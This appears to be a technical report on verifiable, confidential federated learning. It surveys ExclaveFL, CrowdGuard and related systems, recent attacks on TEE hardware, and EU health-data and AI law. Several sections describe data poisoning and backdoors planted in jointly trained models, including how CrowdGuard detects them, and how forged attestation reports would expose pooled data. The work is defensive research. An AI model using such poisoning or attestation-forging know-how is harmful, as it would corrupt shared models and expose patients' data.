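The researchers ran ten rounds of training with four participants on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The two GPT-2 models ran on Nvidia H100s and the rest on CPUs. The table shows how much training speed was lost compared with unprotected machines.

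| Model | Training data | Loss with confidential virtual machines only | Loss with ExclaveFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Wikipedia articles | About 4% | Under 10% |
| DistilGPT2, 82 million | Wikipedia articles | 1% | 6% |
| BERT, 110 million | Medical abstracts | 4% | 8% |
| MobileBERT, 25 million | Medical abstracts | 4% | 5% |
| VGG9, an image network | CIFAR-10 pictures | 4% | 9% |
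| LeNet, a smaller image network | CIFAR-10 pictures | 7% | 11% |

The slowdown stayed below 12% for all six models, and signing caused very little of it. With GPT-2, the whole job took 11,897 seconds instead of 10,721. Coordinating the steps and moving models between them took 697 of the 1,176 extra seconds, because ExclaveFL runs each step in its own virtual machine.

The researchers also timed a cleaning step that removed toxic text rather than identifiers. It took 257 seconds for each participant's share of the Wikipedia articles, which added about 2% to the GPT-2 job's running time.

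Chest scans could slow the system down more than these datasets did. In a separate test, the protected disk delivered data 62% more slowly than an ordinary one. At 150 megabytes a scan, one hospital's scans come to 1.5 terabytes. Reading them all once would take about two hours from an ordinary disk that delivers 200 megabytes a second, and about five and a half hours from a protected one. As with transfers to the GPU, loading batches in advance could hide much of this delay.

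Checking every signature and building the graph took 19 seconds with artificial records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, so there is little reason to leave the audit until the end of training.

### A record can pair approved code with a false output

An exclave measures the code when it loads and hashes the output when the code produces it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that this does not establish which code inside the virtual machine produced the output. If an attacker exploits a bug to take over the running program, the exclave will sign the attacker's output alongside the hash of the approved code.

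This is a realistic worry, since widely used libraries such as PyTorch have had bugs of this kind. A dishonest hospital supplies the files the program opens, so it could prepare one that triggers a bug.

Their own system, EVOLVE, rewrites a program so that a monitor checks nearly every write to memory and every call whose destination is not fixed in advance. The monitor marks the result invalid if anything other than the requested operation changed the output. With EVOLVE, answering a request took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. EVOLVE cannot monitor what a GPU writes, so it could not yet protect the training of a large lung model. The hospitals would have to keep their software libraries up to date and accept only simple file formats.

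### Laminator and Atlas

ExclaveFL records the work of several organisations that train together, whereas *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) helps a single model provider prove facts about a finished model to customers or regulators. Its software runs inside an Intel SGX TEE and signs statements such as the model's accuracy on a particular test set or the proportion of women in the training data. If the five hospitals sold their lung model to a sixth, they could use Laminator to prove the advertised accuracy without handing over the test scans.

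Proof of training added at most 0.32% to the running time. This figure can't be compared with ExclaveFL's 12%, because Duddu and colleagues measured the increase over a program already running in a TEE. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to large language models on Nvidia H100s and adds less than 11% for common operations.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) covers a longer chain, from preparing the data to deploying the model, which would be useful if the hospitals started with an image model that somebody else had pretrained. Each step produces a signed record that includes hashes of the records before it, and a log makes the records available for checking. The record format was first developed to trace edited photographs. In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. It requires everyone to trust the organisation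 that runs the log service, whereas ExclaveFL does not require trust in whoever stores its records.

Duddu and colleagues point out that attestation guarantees which computation ran, but not that it was correct. A signed statement that a company trained with differential privacy would still be genuine if a bug had made the noise too weak. Their design relies on certificates from outside bodies for properties that a program cannot compute, such as where a dataset came from.

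### Unaltered data can still be false

ExclaveFL would stop several attacks that a dishonest contributor could carry out in ordinary federated learning. The bank that sent a weight of −7.15 could not obtain a valid record for it, because the approved training program would not have produced that number. If a contributor adjusted its poisoned data between rounds, the dataset hash would change and reveal the adjustment.

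But an attacker can poison the data before training starts. Suppose an employee at the third hospital labels 250 tumour scans as healthy on Monday, and the hospital commits to its dataset on Tuesday. Every later record will be valid, and the graph will correctly show that the program trained on exactly the files the hospital committed to. Guo and colleagues say they do not aim to detect poisoning before training. Their system can only prove that the hospital ran whatever poisoning check the partners had agreed on.

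Signing data closer to its source would leave less time for someone to alter it unnoticed. Allen and colleagues give the example of a patient who uploads a health record to a company training a diagnostic model. The company cannot tell whether the patient edited or invented the record, but a digital signature from the hospital that issued it would let the company check. A scanner could also sign each image as it takes it. But a person still makes the diagnosis, and a signature would identify that person without showing whether the diagnosis is correct.

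Some kinds of data must obey rules that a program can check. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) studied water plants that jointly train a model to detect attacks on their equipment. Because water is conserved, if a tank with a cross-section of two square metres gains ten litres a second, its water level must rise by 2.5 centimetres in five seconds. Readings invented separately for each sensor will usually break such rules. Before the server accepts an update, the plant must supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its data satisfy the rules without revealing anything else about them.

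The rules accepted all 25 honest datasets. On two of the three test systems, they also rejected every fabrication that broke the relationships between sensors. They worked less well when dishonest plants replayed recordings of real attacks as examples of normal operation. In one system's recordings, nine rules detected only 20 of 35 attacks. The check prevented an estimated 78% (95% confidence interval: 57% to 97%) of the damage that such poisoning did to the model's ability to detect the targeted attacks.

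Nijsse and colleagues assume that a plant trains on the same data it submitted to the check. ExclaveFL could make this assumption verifiable, because the dataset's hash would appear in both the checking record and the training record.

Medicine has few rules as strict as the conservation of mass. A program can reject a record that shows a patient leaving hospital before arriving, but no similar rule can detect a scan with a tumour that has been labelled healthy. To find the wrong label, a person or program has to compare the scan, or the model trained on it, with reliable medical data.

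### Checking what partners may not see

Hashes cannot show what a scan contains, and the hospitals cannot inspect each other's scans without giving up the privacy they set out to protect. They can instead have attested code inspect the scans and release only the result, as the banks could with their updates. The code could check each dataset for duplicate patients or mismatched labels, or test each hospital's model on the others' records.

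*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that tests the models. Each hospital trains a model on its own scans and sends it, encrypted, to a TEE at the server. The server's TEE forwards all five models to a TEE at every hospital, where attested code runs them on local records and votes on which ones look poisoned. The server's TEE then combines the votes, discards the suspicious models and averages the rest. Hospital staff cannot read another hospital's model.

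Because the local records do not contain the trigger, CrowdGuard examines the output of every layer of the network. A backdoor changes some of these outputs even when the final answer is right. For each model, CrowdGuard measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the previous shared model, and compares this with the change in the testing hospital's own model. If statistical tests show that some models stand out, the program removes the smaller group and tests the rest again.

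Dishonest hospitals can also cast dishonest ballots, so the server sorts the ballots into two groups by similarity, discards the smaller group, and adopts the most common ballot in the larger one.

In the main test, nine of 20 participants tried to plant a backdoor in a model trained on CIFAR-10, and made their models resemble those of honest participants. Without a defence, the backdoor worked 80% of the time. Taking the median of the updates blocked it but cut the model's accuracy on ordinary images from 62% to 10%, which is no better than guessing because CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of picture. CrowdGuard blocked the backdoor and kept the accuracy at 62%.

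It also caught every poisoned model and accepted every honest one in the other tests, on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, except in the first round of training from random weights. It accepted every model in that round, but the trained model did not learn the backdoor. It made no mistakes even when each of ten participants had a different kind of picture, which is encouraging for a hospital that is the only one to treat a rare cancer.

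Perfect scores on two collections of small images are still limited evidence. Nijsse and colleagues note that defences often fail when attackers know how they work and design attacks around them. Rieger and colleagues did test attackers who knew the defence, but only with strategies the researchers had devised themselves. Five hospitals would also give the statistical tests very little data, because there would be only two models on each side of the median. The smallest group in the experiments had ten.

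Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds in an SGX TEE, compared with 18.1 seconds on the same kind of processor without one. Chest scans are much larger than CIFAR-10 images, so the hospitals would probably have to test the models on a sample of their records.

CrowdGuard needs a majority of honest participants, so it could tolerate at most two dishonest hospitals out of five. A hospital running approved code can still cast a dishonest vote by giving that code false data to test the models on. Adding ExclaveFL's records could force each hospital to vote using the same dataset it trains on, but that dataset may be false too.

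The two systems also need different things from the hardware. An attacker who can forge attestation reports defeats both. If an attacker can only read a TEE's memory, a full version of ExclaveFL would still produce reliable records. With CrowdGuard, a hospital that can read the memory of the TEE on its own premises would obtain the other four hospitals' models and could try to use those models to reconstruct patients' scans.

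## Attacks on the hardware, 2025 to 2026

Anyone who can forge an attestation report can pass off their own program as the one the contributors approved. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published three attacks that forge such reports on current server chips, and a fourth that leaks data from AMD's confidential virtual machines. All four come from researchers' tests, not from known thefts.

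| Attack | Published | Products affected | What the attacker needs | Special equipment | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, indirectly Nvidia's confidential GPUs | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD call it out of scope and plan no fix |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | $159 in parts | Both already exclude physical attacks |
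| Mior | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware | An ordinary device such as a graphics card | AMD is issuing fixes |
| SKYFALL | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | None | AMD is issuing fixes |

### TEE.fail: signing keys from fully updated machines

Intel's early TEEs, on PC processors, could protect only about 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to *deterministic* encryption, which always turns the same value at the same memory address into the same scrambled text. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call this a step back and base their attack on it.

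If a training program writes each patient's label, healthy or tumour, to the same place in encrypted memory, someone watching that memory may see only two encrypted values, one for each label. If they know one patient's label, they can work out all the others.

The researchers watched memory traffic through an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the processor, and used repetitions in the traffic to recover cryptographic keys. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand equipment for under $1,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a three-minute attack, while a forum review, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, gives about 15 minutes. Either would be short enough for a technician with a reason to be at the server to carry out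 the attack.

On Intel machines, the researchers obtained the key used to authenticate a processor's attestation reports. The machines were fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". Anyone with such a key can sign any report on any computer, including one without a TEE. According to the forum review, a forged TDX report passed at the highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsense.

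The results on AMD's chips were less severe. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library running in a confidential virtual machine, despite a newer AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. But those keys belonged to the software in the virtual machine. AMD keeps its attestation key in a separate security processor, and the researchers do not report obtaining it.

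Nvidia's GPUs rely on the confidential virtual machine that controls them, so a forged TDX report undermines their protection too. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, a GPU's report also does not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. The researchers could therefore present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own, and run programs without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. A hospital that demanded reports on the virtual machine and the GPU would have accepted both.

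### DDRop: old data in place of new

Server TEEs also lack *freshness*, a guarantee that memory contains the latest value written to it. The processor can decrypt old values as well as new ones. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with an interposer that discards chosen writes, so the processor keeps working with old data. If a program tried to change a privacy setting from ε = 50 to the stricter ε = 1 and the interposer discarded that write, the program would continue using 50 and report no error.

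The researchers used this weakness to take control of memory that TDX should protect. They read another virtual machine's data and gave a rogue virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, which the hardware then signed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

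TDX has an optional stricter mode that prevents some of this tampering. The researchers switched another customer's virtual machine into a readable debug mode only with the default setting. But they could forge the measurement of their own virtual machine with either setting, which is enough for an attacker to obtain a hospital's key. DDRop also interferes with AMD's virtual machines, but the researchers report forged attestation only for Intel.

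The parts cost $159 per device when ordered for ten devices, excluding labour and development. The team has published its designs, so an imitator could skip most of the development. Unlike earlier interposers for current memory, the device does not slow the memory down, which makes it harder to notice. After one visit to install it, the attacker can do the rest through software.

### Mior and SKYFALL: attacks without opening the server

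Physical security does not protect against Mior, an attack by a malicious host. *Mior* (2026) describes how the host can interfere with SEV-SNP while the server starts, so that some of its memory protections never take effect. The host can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In a separate test, the ETH Zurich researchers gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. The security processor signed the false report, so they did not need to steal AMD's signing key.

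The attacker has to control the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card. A cloud provider controls all three, and a server for training an imaging model already has graphics cards. The team tested only one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, but considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

In April 2026 another team at ETH Zurich, which shared some members with the Mior team, disclosed Fabricked. Like Mior, it read and changed protected memory and forged reports through software alone. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* gives Fabricked's success rate as 100%. Mior uses a separate flaw, so the fix for Fabricked does not stop it.

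*SKYFALL* describes a more limited attack, in which privileged software can recover data that a confidential virtual machine leaves behind inside the processor. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key this way, though they had changed the test machine's operating system to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could reach that moment with an existing technique for running a virtual machine step by step. The attack does not change data or forge a report, but a stolen disk key could be enough to read a hospital's scans.

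### A valid report from the wrong machine

An attacker may not need to forge a report. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) summarised research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on *attested TLS*, which combines attestation with the encryption that secures web pages. A client could check a valid report from a legitimate server and still encrypt its data for a compromised machine elsewhere. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

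The flaw affected Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. It matters for joint training because the hospitals and banks would send their keys or model updates over this kind of connection. The confidential federated learning design, for example, puts the attestation report into the server's certificate, so its developers would need to check whether an attacker could divert its connections.

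In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, accepts the finding but objects to headlines that called the core trust mechanism broken. It says that developers need to replace one way of binding attestation to a connection, and that its own products already use a safer pattern, in which the client attests the server before providing any secrets. Anjuna has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is right that a better protocol can repair this flaw without new chips, which is not true of DDRop. The seven failures suggest that the repair needs more care than a small adjustment.

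### One forged report and five datasets

Suppose the five hospitals have uploaded their encrypted scans to a shared cloud, as in Citadel++. Each hospital will give its key to any program whose report shows the approved measurement.

A dishonest administrator at the cloud provider starts a different program and gives it the measurement of the approved key service. Each of the five hospitals checks the signature, the certificate and the measurement, finds nothing wrong, and sends its key. The administrator can already copy the encrypted files from storage, so with the five keys they can read all 50,000 scans without starting a training run or interfering with the hospitals' computers.

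Mior would be the most relevant of the four attacks, because Citadel++ runs on AMD's SEV-SNP and the provider controls the hypervisor. On a system that accepts Intel's reports, a key stolen with TEE.fail would be enough, and the attacker could have stolen it from a machine they bought for the purpose.

Pooling data can leave the average loss unchanged while making a total loss much more likely. Suppose any one site has a 2% chance of a break-in. Five separate hospitals with 10,000 scans each and one pooled site with 50,000 can both expect to lose 1,000 scans. But the pooled site has a 2% chance of losing everything, while the chance of all five hospitals being broken into independently is about one in 300 million. The pooled site is also a more attractive target, so its risk is probably higher than a single hospital's.

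In federated learning, an attacker who forges the central server's report obtains only the model updates, which reveal much less if each hospital has added noise. In Citadel++, software inside the TEEs adds the noise, so it offers no protection once the attacker has the keys to the original scans.

A forged report could also let the attacker run an altered training program that leaves out the noise or plants a backdoor. If the hospitals found out, they could discard the model and train another, but they could not take back the scans, and changing the keys would not protect files the attacker had already copied.

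An attacker might also take a shared key directly. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret, a blockchain network that keeps contract data confidential in SGX. All its validators hold the same master key. The researchers extracted a private key from one machine's TEE, which let them obtain the master key and with it the whole network's confidential data. For joint training, this is a good reason to give every dataset its own key and delete each key as soon as the program no longer needs it.

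### What the makers promised

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the physical attacks work. Intel (2025) states that when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replayed data, and notes that it described these limits in 2021. Intel's reply to TEE.fail, *TEE.fail* (2025), did not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise rules out mitigations because the technical paper on SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks.

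Chuang and colleagues answer that makers designed server TEEs for data centres where the operator provides physical security, but many applications use them precisely to avoid trusting the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that confidential computing should protect data "even from the cloud provider". They say an attacker could get the necessary physical access through a dishonest insider, by tampering with parts before they reach the data centre, or through an order from a government or the police.

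Both sides have a point. The makers published the limits, and stronger protection for a terabyte of memory is still a research problem. But a hospital that reads "protected from the cloud provider" is unlikely to realise that the protection doesn't cover the provider's technicians. It would be more accurate to say that fully patched TEEs protect against the provider's software and remote administrators.

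A maker's stated threat model also doesn't fully determine which attacks it fixes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, but AMD released fixes for several processor generations in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. Intel has said it cannot change the memory encryption in its current processors with an update. Whether a maker fixes a physical attack therefore seems to depend partly on how easily it can do so.

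There is no such dispute over Mior, because it breaks a protection that AMD promised. The researchers told The Hacker News that AMD's threat model "explicitly distrusts" the start-up firmware. ANSSI similarly says confidential computing aims to remove the provider's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor from what the customer has to trust.

### Patches, guarded buildings and known machines

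AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior and a low-level processor update for SKYFALL, both dated 12 August 2026. But AMD planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware only in November for SKYFALL and December for Mior. Server makers then have to issue their own updates, and cloud providers have to install them, so in early December 2026 the hospitals cannot assume that a rented AMD server is safe from Mior.

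Contributors depend on the provider, the party they are guarding against, to install the firmware update. They can set a minimum firmware version and reject any attestation report that shows an older one. This helps as long as an attacker cannot fake both the version and the measurement.

Patches also tend to block one attack route at a time. SKYFALL exploited gaps in the existing fixes for a group of AMD flaws disclosed in July 2025. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed in November. Some of those vulnerabilities still have no fix.

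A guarded data centre is the main defence against TEE.fail and DDRop. It makes sense to train in a building the software company does not control, so that the company would have to bribe or deceive someone inside to reach the hardware. Guards do little against an employee with a legitimate reason to open the server, or against a court order. Hosting the project at one of the five hospitals would give that hospital's staff physical access to the other four hospitals' data.

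The hospitals could also tie attestation to known machines. Intel suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which users accept attestation reports only from individual processors in places they consider secure. Several blockchain projects have started to adopt such checks.

A list blocks the cheapest way to forge a report, which is to buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate a machine in any data centre. The hospitals would reject that server's certificate even if it was genuine, because the server isn't listed, so the attacker would have to tamper with a listed machine. A list could also make it harder to divert a connection, if the protocol ties the connection to the listed machine. But the provider usually supplies the list and could include a machine it has tampered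 with. Mior could also run on a listed server in a well-guarded building.

New hardware will not solve the problem soon. In October 2026 Intel announced that its forthcoming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to support SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX. Projects that run in SGX, such as Laminator and CrowdGuard, will eventually have to move, but moving to TDX will not protect them from TEE.fail or DDRop, which affect it too. Intel plans to add protected connections to devices and quantum-resistant encryption, but neither would stop memory from returning old data.

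TDX also currently depends on an Intel SGX enclave to certify its attestation keys, and Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from that enclave. Intel will presumably need another arrangement for processors without SGX. Keeping the key in separate hardware, as AMD does, would remove the weakness that TEE.fail exploited but not the one behind DDRop.

### SENTRA: splitting the data across several TEEs

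Another response is to accept that some TEEs will fail and make sure that none holds a readable dataset. SENTRA, the system by Zarezadeh and colleagues, does this by giving each TEE only secret shares of the data.

Splitting would help little if an attacker could use one forged report to pose as every TEE in the group. SENTRA therefore attests all participating TEEs together and enforces "hardware exclusivity" before any of them can receive a share. This presumably means that one processor cannot appear as several participants. An attacker with a single stolen key could then pose as only one participant.

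SENTRA can also recover from a failed machine, in about eight seconds in tests. That requires some redundancy, so an attacker may not need every share. Suppose each of the five hospitals hosts one TEE, any three shares are enough to rebuild the data, and each TEE has a 5% chance of a break-in. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

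That is about one in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single TEE holding everything. But this holds only if the break-ins are independent. If one cloud provider ran all five TEEs on the same AMD processors, an administrator who could use Mior on one could use it on the others, and the risk would stay close to one in 20. The hospitals would gain most by using different operators and, if the software allows it, chips from different makers.

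The system can also replace the shares as machines join or leave. A share stolen before a replacement should not combine with one stolen after it, which gives an attacker less time to collect enough of them. SENTRA protects its stored data from *rollback*, the substitution of an older version, but that safeguard may not catch DDRop, which interferes with memory while a program is using it.

Splitting limits the damage from a single forged report more than the other available responses do, but it relies on multi-party computation, which is still slow. For a large imaging model, the hospitals would more realistically keep the scans on their own systems, add noise to their updates and use a TEE for the central server, so that a forged report would expose much less.

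### Attacks on designs that need only integrity

Attacks that only read memory should do little harm to an exclave, the integrity-only environment proposed for ExclaveFL. The table covers a full version of the exclave, whose signing key never leaves a security processor.

| Attack | What the attacker gains | Would the exclave's records stay reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Secrets from memory | Yes, because the signing key is not in memory |
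| SKYFALL | Secrets left inside the main processor | Probably |
| Diverted connection | Data meant for another machine | Yes, because auditors check signed records |
| DDRop | Control over which data the program uses, and forged TDX reports | No |
| Mior | Control of memory, and forged AMD reports | No |

TEE.fail supports the reasoning behind exclaves. On Intel's chips, reading memory was enough to obtain a key that can sign false reports. But the tested version of ExclaveFL has a similar weakness, because it keeps its signing key on the main processor.

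Other recent attacks undermine integrity without reading data, so removing secrets from a design does not protect against them. CISPA, a German research centre, reported that its researchers could use an attack called StackWarp to manipulate programs in AMD's confidential virtual machines without access to readable data. StackWarp affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and AMD has a processor update for it. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a report that a malicious hypervisor could make the security processor read outdated memory and lose a virtual machine's recent changes. The effect resembles that of DDRop, but the attacker does not need physical access to the server.

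Physical attacks are a particular problem for ExclaveFL because a participant that might cheat owns its own server. A hospital that wants to hide its failure to remove patients' names already has physical access to the machine. The other four hospitals could ask that hospital to train on a rented machine in an independent data centre, but it would then have to trust the data centre with its scans.

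In a pooled project, a forged record would do less damage than a forged report. It could hide poisoning or the use of files that still contain patients' names, but it would not give the dishonest hospital access to the other four hospitals' scans.

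## European law on shared health data and poisoning

From March 2029, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which establishes the European Health Data Space (EHDS), will require most hospitals in the EU to make patient records available for research, including training AI models. The EHDS rules cover who may read the records and what those readers may take away. Two other laws matter for joint training. The AI Act deals with poisoning, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, determines who is responsible for personal data while a cloud provider's machines process them.

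### Who must share, and for what

The EHDS duty applies to "health data holders", such as hospitals, biobanks and makers of medical devices. It exempts individual researchers and microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover), unless a member state includes them. All other holders must supply data in 17 categories on request, including patient records, genetic data and clinical trials. Holders cannot generally refuse because the data contain trade secrets, but officials must refuse access if it would put those secrets at serious risk and no safeguard is good enough.

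Each country appoints a *health data access body*, a public authority that decides on applications, collects the data from holders and gives successful applicants access. A hospital has three months to deliver the data, or six in justified cases. If it misses the deadline, the access body can fine it for each day of delay. A holder that breaches its duties can also be fined up to €10 million or, for a business, 2% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

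Article 53 expressly permits training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems. The training must be part of health research that serves public health or the quality and safety of care, and must aim to benefit people such as patients and doctors. Companies can apply, because the regulation reserves only three of its six permitted purposes for public bodies. Nobody may use the data for advertising or to refuse someone insurance.

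The sharing rules start on 26 March 2029 for most data, including ordinary patient records and the scans in them. They extend to genetic data and data from clinical trials and research cohorts on 26 March 2031. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the timetable of the AI Act, did not amend the EHDS.

Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but opting out affects only permits that an access body approves afterwards. If a patient opts out halfway through a training run, their scan can stay in the dataset.

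### What a secure processing environment must do

Researchers with a permit work in a *secure processing environment*, a controlled workspace that resembles UK Biobank's platform. Under Article 73, only people named in the permit may enter, each through their own account, and they may see only the data the permit covers. The access body must use "state-of-the-art technical and organisational measures" to minimise the risk that anyone reads, copies, changes or removes data without authorisation. Only a limited number of identifiable people may add or alter records. The body must also arrange regular audits, some by outsiders.

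The environment has to keep access logs for at least a year, and longer if auditors need them. A year could be too short for investigating poisoning, since doctors might use a model for several years before anyone discovers a backdoor. Hospitals would do well to ask for the logs to be kept for as long as the model is in use.

Users may download only non-personal data. The access body must review every download request, an output check that UK Biobank lacked. A user who extracts personal data risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

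Article 73 contains no special rule for trained models. A model that can reproduce a patient's record would hardly count as non-personal, so the access body will have to judge how likely a model is to do this before releasing its weights. Federated learning between several environments would be harder, because model updates can reveal records too. The access body would apparently have to review each update that leaves an environment for a central server, and training may take hundreds of rounds.

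Neither Article 73 nor its explanatory recital mentions TEEs. An access body could decide that the state of the art includes them, especially if it rents servers from a cloud provider, but the regulation does not require this. The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set detailed technical requirements. It adopted separate rules on dataset descriptions in September 2026, according to Europalov's *Det europeiske helsedataområdet* (2026), a Norwegian record of EU legislation. It does not appear to have published a draft on secure environments by early December.

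The EHDS therefore relies on the kind of trusted custodian that TEEs are meant to replace. The access body can receive readable records, combine them and remove the names. A TEE could protect patients from the company that runs the access body's servers, but it would not protect them from a careless access body.

Technical enforcement also has gaps. Tauscher, Kari and Gersch (2026), in *From regulation to realisation*, designed an environment with a separate workspace for each permit and an airlock for results. They found that enforcing the conditions of a permit and providing a complete audit trail remained open problems. A permit might allow a company to train a model for lung cancer, but software cannot easily tell whether the company plans another use.

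### The AI Act's rule on poisoning

Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data. The article also covers poisoned pretrained components, such as an image model that hospitals use as a starting point.

The duty falls on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its name. A hospital that supplies false labels does not breach Article 15 unless it is also the provider. The company would be wise to guard against contributors as well as outsiders, because the article's passage on poisoning is not limited to "unauthorised third parties". That phrase appears in the article's general rule on cybersecurity, where it might seem to exclude a hospital that the company invited to contribute.

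Article 15 does not specify how many poisoned records a system must withstand or which test it must pass. Good benchmark scores would be weak evidence of compliance, because poisoned models in several experiments scored about as well as clean ones. The company may also have to look for poison in scans that it has no right to see, and attested checks inside a TEE are one of the few ways to do that.

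EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of legislation, lists the AI Act as in force and amended by the July 2026 regulation. The amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need to meet EU safety rules

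The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date should apply to a model that finds lung cancer. The banks' fraud detector probably falls outside the high-risk rules, because the Act exempts fraud detection from its credit-scoring category.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore sell its lung model in July 2028 without meeting Article 15, so hospitals that buy one around that time should ask the seller about data poisoning.

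### Are encrypted records personal data for the operator?

Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data. A *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf, under a contract, and has its own security duties. If encrypted scans in a TEE are not personal data for the company that operates it, that company is neither a controller nor a processor of the scans. Their status as personal data depends on whether anyone could identify the patients by means "reasonably likely" to be used, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology.

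The leading case concerns *pseudonymised* data, in which codes replace names and somebody keeps the key linking them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It passed coded responses to Deloitte, a consultancy, but kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the dispute in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P).

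The Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data in every case or for everyone. William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* explains that pseudonymisation can, depending on the circumstances, prevent people other than the controller from identifying anyone. The SRB still had to inform people about Deloitte, because that duty depended on the SRB's own position when it collected the comments. The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

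On a reading that favours the operator, the encrypted scans it holds are not personal data. Deloitte could read the comments and lacked only the names, whereas the operator of a working TEE cannot read any of the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published draft guidelines in July 2026 that support this relative approach. Under the draft, the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

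On the stricter reading, the scans remain personal data for the operator too. The SRB kept its key away from Deloitte, but a TEE's operator runs the machine that decrypts the scans. The operator also works for the hospitals, much like a hosting company, and earlier EDPB guidance generally treats such companies as processors even if their customers encrypt their data. The hardware attacks strengthen this reading, especially Mior, which a cloud provider could carry out without opening the server. However, the Court has generally discounted illegal means of identification, and an administrator who broke into a hospital's TEE would usually be committing a crime.

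The most relevant guidance from a regulator is IMY's *Trusted execution environments for connected vehicles* (2026), from the Swedish data protection authority. It examined a plan by Volvo to process video from its trucks in TEEs run by a mobile network operator. IMY concluded that the GDPR applies to Volvo at every stage, including inside the TEE. It said that providers of such services are typically processors, but that several facts pointed the other way for this operator:

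- Volvo controlled the encryption keys and the attestation checks.
- The operator had no technical way to read the video, even for support or repairs.
- Each TEE existed only while it was needed and stored nothing afterwards.

IMY compared several kinds of service, including a cleaning company, which works around office files but is not normally there to process them. Its conclusion is cautious because the service was not yet running, and it concerns the operator's role more than the status of encrypted data. IMY also warned that TEEs do not guarantee compliance and that the controller must be able to show that the barrier works in practice, which would be difficult for a hospital that rents an AMD server without the fix for Mior.

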